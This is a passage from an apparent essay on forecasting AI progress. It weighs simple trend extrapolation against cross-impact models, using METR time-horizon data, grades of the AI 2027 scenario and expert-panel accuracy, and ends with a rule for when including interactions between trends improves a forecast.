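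Bañuls and colleagues don't compare the model with a baseline. Based on the executives' starting probabilities, always guessing the likelier outcome would miss about 33% of the nine events on average, or 30% of the four results. The model did far better, but the starting probabilities describe the firm's past. If most projects went well in the test year, predicting success every time would have missed fewer than 30%. Bañuls and colleagues don't report how many projects succeeded.

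A harder baseline would use the four starting facts without any cross-impacts. For example, a manager could predict good results if at most one of the four facts is unfavorable and bad results otherwise. Bañuls and colleagues list the model's 64 forecasts of results, which cover all 16 combinations of starting facts. The manager's rule agrees with 58 of them, and two of the other six favor neither outcome. Some combinations are more common than others, so the rule might do better or worse on real projects. But most of the model's accuracy probably came from knowing how each project started, and little from the cross-impacts.

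The test may also make the model look better than it is, because the facts came from finished projects. Whoever judged afterwards whether the team had understood the customer's needs probably knew whether the customer was happy. The study is also not independent, since one of its authors, Murray Turoff, developed the version of the cross-impact method it uses.

Even a flawless result would be weak evidence about AI in 2030. The executives had managed similar projects for more than 20 years, so they had records of how often each event happened. Nobody has such records for a funding cut in an industry that has never borrowed on this scale. The team also told the model what had happened at the start of each project, whereas someone forecasting AI has to estimate the chance of a funding cut before estimating its effects. An error in the first estimate carries over to every estimate that depends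 on it.

### Simple and complex methods in other fields

Researchers in business and economics have compared simple and complex forecasting methods for decades. In a 1984 review of extrapolation methods, J. Scott Armstrong found 28 comparisons in which the simpler method was at least as accurate and 11 in which the more complex one was more accurate. Green and Armstrong extended the search to other kinds of methods in *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015) and found 97 comparisons in 32 papers.

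| Type of method | Comparisons | Simple method as good or better | Extra error of the complex methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 4 | 4 | 28% |
| Extrapolation | 62 | 51 | 28% |
| Causal models | 23 | 19 | 25% |
| Combined forecasts | 8 | 7 | 24% |

The causal models are the most relevant to interactions. Armstrong found five studies that tested whether simultaneous equations, in which several quantities affect one another, improve forecasts. Accuracy did not improve in any of them, although economists had expected it to. In a study of air passenger traffic, exponential smoothing, which gives recent data more weight, had errors about 11% lower than the average of ten complex econometric models, even though those models used more information.

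However, Green and Armstrong call a method simple if forecast users can understand it, even if it has many variables. By this definition, a short cross-impact table might be simple. In one of their examples, a model of US presidential elections that gave equal weight to all 27 variables from nine earlier models had errors 29% lower than the best of the nine. The gain came from adding causes without estimating a separate strength for each. For AI, this suggests that listing the main links and their directions is more useful than measuring each link precisely.

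Green and Armstrong also chose which methods to call simple, and they counted ties in favor of simplicity. They describe their estimates as crude. A commentary published the same year, *Is there a golden rule?* (2015), argues that no single extrapolation method suits every problem and that no simple rule applies automatically.

The M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, come closer to a fair test. Forecasters apply their methods to the same data series, and the organizers compare the results with figures the forecasters haven't seen. Green and Armstrong calculate that errors were lower with the simplest suitable methods than with complex ones, by 34% in the first competition (1982), 27% in the second (1993) and only 1% in the third (2000). They attribute the shrinking gap partly to entrants who had learned to use simple methods.

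Complex methods have won more recent competitions. The winner of the fourth, in 2018, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, though entries that relied on machine learning alone did poorly. In the fifth, in 2020, machine-learning methods won at forecasting the sales of Walmart products. These methods learned patterns from thousands of related series. A forecaster of AI compute has one series and a few years of data, so the earlier competitions are probably the better guide.

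### Whether people can judge links

Cross-impact methods also depend on experts' ability to judge how one event would change another. Gordon called it "unproved" that such judgments are more accurate, and left open whether they are even easier to make.

Reasoning alone about how each party would react may be a poor way to fill in a cross-impact table. Green and Armstrong asked naval postgraduate students and novices to think through each party's aims and likely reactions in nine conflicts, then predict what the parties would decide. Both groups did little better than the 28% accuracy expected from guessing. Forecasts from people who acted out the roles had 41% less error. An expert who estimates how lenders would respond to a cut in Microsoft's spending faces a similar task, so a simulated negotiation might do better for links that depend on a few large companies or governments.

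The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a different use of conditional questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. The researchers asked each person which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The team turned the answers, which it calls conditional trees, into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate.

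The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. They counted a question as informative if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecast a lot, so a question about a dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen scores low. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

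Brier scores can express the same idea. In the invented network for 2030, a compute slowdown has a 40% chance, so a forecaster who knows only that expects a score of about 0.24. Knowing whether a funding cut happens would lower the expected score to 0.19, a reduction of 23%. Knowing whether a power shortage happens would lower it by only 2%. A forecaster using this network should therefore spend far more time on the funding question.

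The institute's result measures how much people expect to change their minds, not whether their new forecasts would be right. The sample was also small, at eight people. As questions reach their deadlines from 2030, the institute hopes to check whether forecasters update as they said they would. The method is labor-intensive and took more than 20 long interviews.

### How AI forecasts have done

The target dates of many AI forecasts have now passed, but hardly anyone made the same forecast both with and without interactions. These forecasts still show how far and in which direction extrapolating a simple trend can be wrong.

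In January 2026, METR's trend since 2019 implied that the longest time horizon would be a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in METR's November update, the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. The trend forecast was therefore about half the reported figure.

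The miss came from the choice of period. Starting from about five hours at the end of 2025, the long-run doubling time of seven months gives 16 hours a year later, and the recent one of four months gives 40. The longer period made the horizon forecast too low and the compute forecast for the end of 2026 too high. In both cases the recent rate gave the better one-year forecast. The November figure barely changes the forecast for 2030. If the horizon grows from 40 hours at the long-run rate, it reaches about 7,700 hours at the end of 2030, close to the baseline of 7,200.

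Errors in METR's measurements make forecasts harder to score. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would affect both the starting point and the outcome, so forecasters should compare growth rates, and should compare horizons only if they come from the same set of tasks. METR's November update added longer tasks, which makes the 40 hours less comparable with the earlier five hours.

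The same proportional increase in task length also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A growth rate fitted to the years when models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range would be too high, which is a reason to be cautious about the fast rate since 2023. But horizons have kept doubling quickly well beyond 30 minutes, so this cannot fully explain the fast growth.

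One change in the trend may come from an interaction. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence. In the scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, AI makes software research at the leading company 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The match is weak evidence for the scenario's forecast because its figure describes how much AI helps researchers, while METR's describes how fast scores rise, which could also increase because of more compute.

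### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 is the best-documented forecast built around a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. Its authors have graded it twice. In February, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The table adds later outcomes, using Anthropic as the leading company.

| Prediction | AI 2027 or its model | Outcome |
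|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First AI developer valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2026 | $55 billion | $68 billion |
| Leading company's value, 2026 | $2.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
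| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 120 hours | About 7 hours |

The last outcome is an estimate that assumes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as for Claude Mythos Preview. The prediction looks about 17 times too high, and it would still look far too high if the estimate had a large error. If horizons doubled every four months from April 2025, extending the seven-month trend from that date would give a forecast about four times too low. The simple trend did better on this measure, although both forecasts missed badly. In February, the AI Futures Project had judged that horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of the scenario's model. The model's trajectory gets steeper over time, so this early agreement was a poor guide to later accuracy.

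Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a 2025 AI Digest survey whose respondents made similar errors. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% at the end of the year, but it was 81%, and they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of two. Someone who had known the true score and lowered the revenue forecast accordingly would have made the revenue error worse.

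*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's later grading, puts progress at between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65% in February. It is hard to tell how much of that rise is real, because the project had meanwhile removed its old benchmark and compute predictions and split one estimate into two. The averaging method also affects the result. The February figure was an average over categories, but the mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%, because seven of the 15 concerned compute. The project also judges its qualitative section on mid-2026 to be "more of a miss", mainly because China has not consolidated its AI companies as the scenario described.

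Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, reports that the project's 2025 model gave December 2028 for superhuman coders, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to right. This is only his current opinion, since no one has built a superhuman coder yet, but it fits the general evidence that forecasters should trust a complex model's output less than its stated uncertainty suggests.

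*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), kept by an outside reader, lists 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, or 61% of the 44 judged testable so far. Counts like this are hard to interpret without a baseline. The annual State of AI Report has the same problem. Its team has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate is impressive if the predictions were surprising and poor if they were obvious, and the team gave no probabilities that would show which they were.

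### What expert panels got right

Panels that give probabilities are easier to score. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

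The Brier score for that forecast is (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get. But the experts were much further off about the date. If the chance was the same every year, 60% over 15 years means about 6% a year, so they gave such an early success a very small probability. If they expected the chance to rise with time, that probability was smaller still. One surprise is some evidence that the whole panel is too cautious, but it isn't enough to show it.

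In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Knowing a field well therefore gave no general advantage on short-term questions, even though it should help in judging how the field's trends interact.

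Survey forecasts of distant milestones have been unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in one year, to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. Rewording a question can change the answer by 10 to 15 years. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard of forecasts that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2024, finds that expert medians for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years.

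Repeated revisions in one direction suggest a flaw in the forecasts. Someone who expects to lower an estimate next year should lower it now, so good forecasts should be as likely to be revised up as down. So far, forecasters would have done better to extend the trend in their own past revisions than to trust their latest estimate.

The same panel could provide the missing test of whether including interactions improves forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of questions about AI's effect on AI research, company valuations and data center construction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the panel answered one of its first questions again and forecast METR's time horizons. If the institute asked the same people how each trend would affect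 the others, it could later compare those answers with their separate forecasts.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues see the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field. Artificial general intelligence, which they define as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, has not arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. They warn that people who forecast precise short-term questions well may do badly on vague long-term ones. Independent researchers have rarely tried to reproduce the influential models or test their assumptions. The review contains no forecast of its own, and language models drafted most of its text under the researchers' direction.

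The tests that could settle forecasts also become less useful as models' scores level off. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects. When researchers introduced it in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 reached 86% in 2023, close to the level of human experts, and later models have clustered in the high 80s. A forecast of MMLU scores in 2026 would have been nearly useless, whatever method produced it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that organizations outside the leading laboratories keep tests secret and update them regularly.

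Forecasts can also change the outcome. Moore's law began as an observation about the number of components on a chip, and chip makers later planned around it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since any company that fell behind the curve would lose to its competitors. Sarma and colleagues expect AI forecasts to have similar effects, because optimistic ones attract money and talent, and pessimistic ones may discourage both.

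Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. When an industry adopts a trend as its target, extrapolation looks more accurate than it would if nobody had published the trend. A warning about a bottleneck can look less accurate because people act on it. If a forecast of power shortages persuades developers to order more turbines and batteries, the shortage shrinks, and the forecast scores badly although it was useful. A fair test would have to record what the forecasters expected people to do in response. That is one reason to ask conditional questions, such as how much compute will be running if no one speeds up grid connections.

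### When to include interactions

Suppose a link between two trends changes the outcome by d on the logarithmic scale, and a forecaster can estimate d with a standard error of s. Leaving the link out adds d² to the expected squared error, and including it adds s². Including the link therefore improves the forecast only if d is larger than s. Even a real effect can be worth leaving out if the estimate is too imprecise.

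| Question | Estimated effect of the links | d | s | Include them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at the end of 2027, with power limits | −20% | 0.2 | About 0.25 | Little to gain |
| Compute at the end of 2030, with population aging | +10% | 0.1 | At least 0.1 | No |
| Compute at the end of 2030, with power and funding limits | −64% | 1.0 | About 0.55 | Yes |

For 2027, s reflects uncertainty about how many of this year's chips already have electricity, which alone changes the power-limited total by more than 20%. For aging, s reflects the rough assumptions behind the estimate. For power and funding in 2030, s comes from the 80% range of 0.4 to 1.7 billion H100-equivalents, which rests on judgment. If the true uncertainty were twice as large, leaving out the limits would work just as well. General evidence on complex models suggests the uncertainty may well be larger than forecasters think,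 so the case for including the limits is strong but not certain.

Including interactions adds mostly noise to forecasts of about a year, a period for which companies have already ordered their chips and signed their power contracts. It also adds mostly noise when a trend is stable and its inputs are all growing about as fast as before, because the fitted line already includes the average effect of the interactions. In the Hormuz case, treating helium as a bottleneck gave a worse forecast than extrapolation.

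Interactions are worth including when an input is about to become the bottleneck, as electricity may before 2030. Armstrong (1999), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, reaches a similar view from other fields. He warns that extrapolation is inaccurate when trends break and recommends causal models for large changes, though he prefers a single equation grounded in theory to a large system of equations. He adds that multiplying uncertain factors is risky because the errors multiply too. A short calculation of what power and funding would allow fits this advice better than a model with dozens of linked variables.

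A forecaster estimating the probability that several events all happen should always consider how the events are linked. Adding a few conditional probabilities takes little effort. Checking that they are consistent matters more than refining them.

Forecasts for policy questions need links between trends even if the links don't improve accuracy, because a trend line alone cannot show what a decision would change. Armstrong lists comparing interventions among the main uses of causal models. The forecaster should still report the baseline next to the model's forecast, so that readers can see how much the assumed links change the result.

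It also helps to decide in advance which observations would justify a change of method. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. For compute, the equivalent would be a year in which power capacity at AI data centers grew much more slowly than chip sales while efficiency improved at its usual pace. Until something like that happens, a forecaster looking one year ahead should start from the recent trend.
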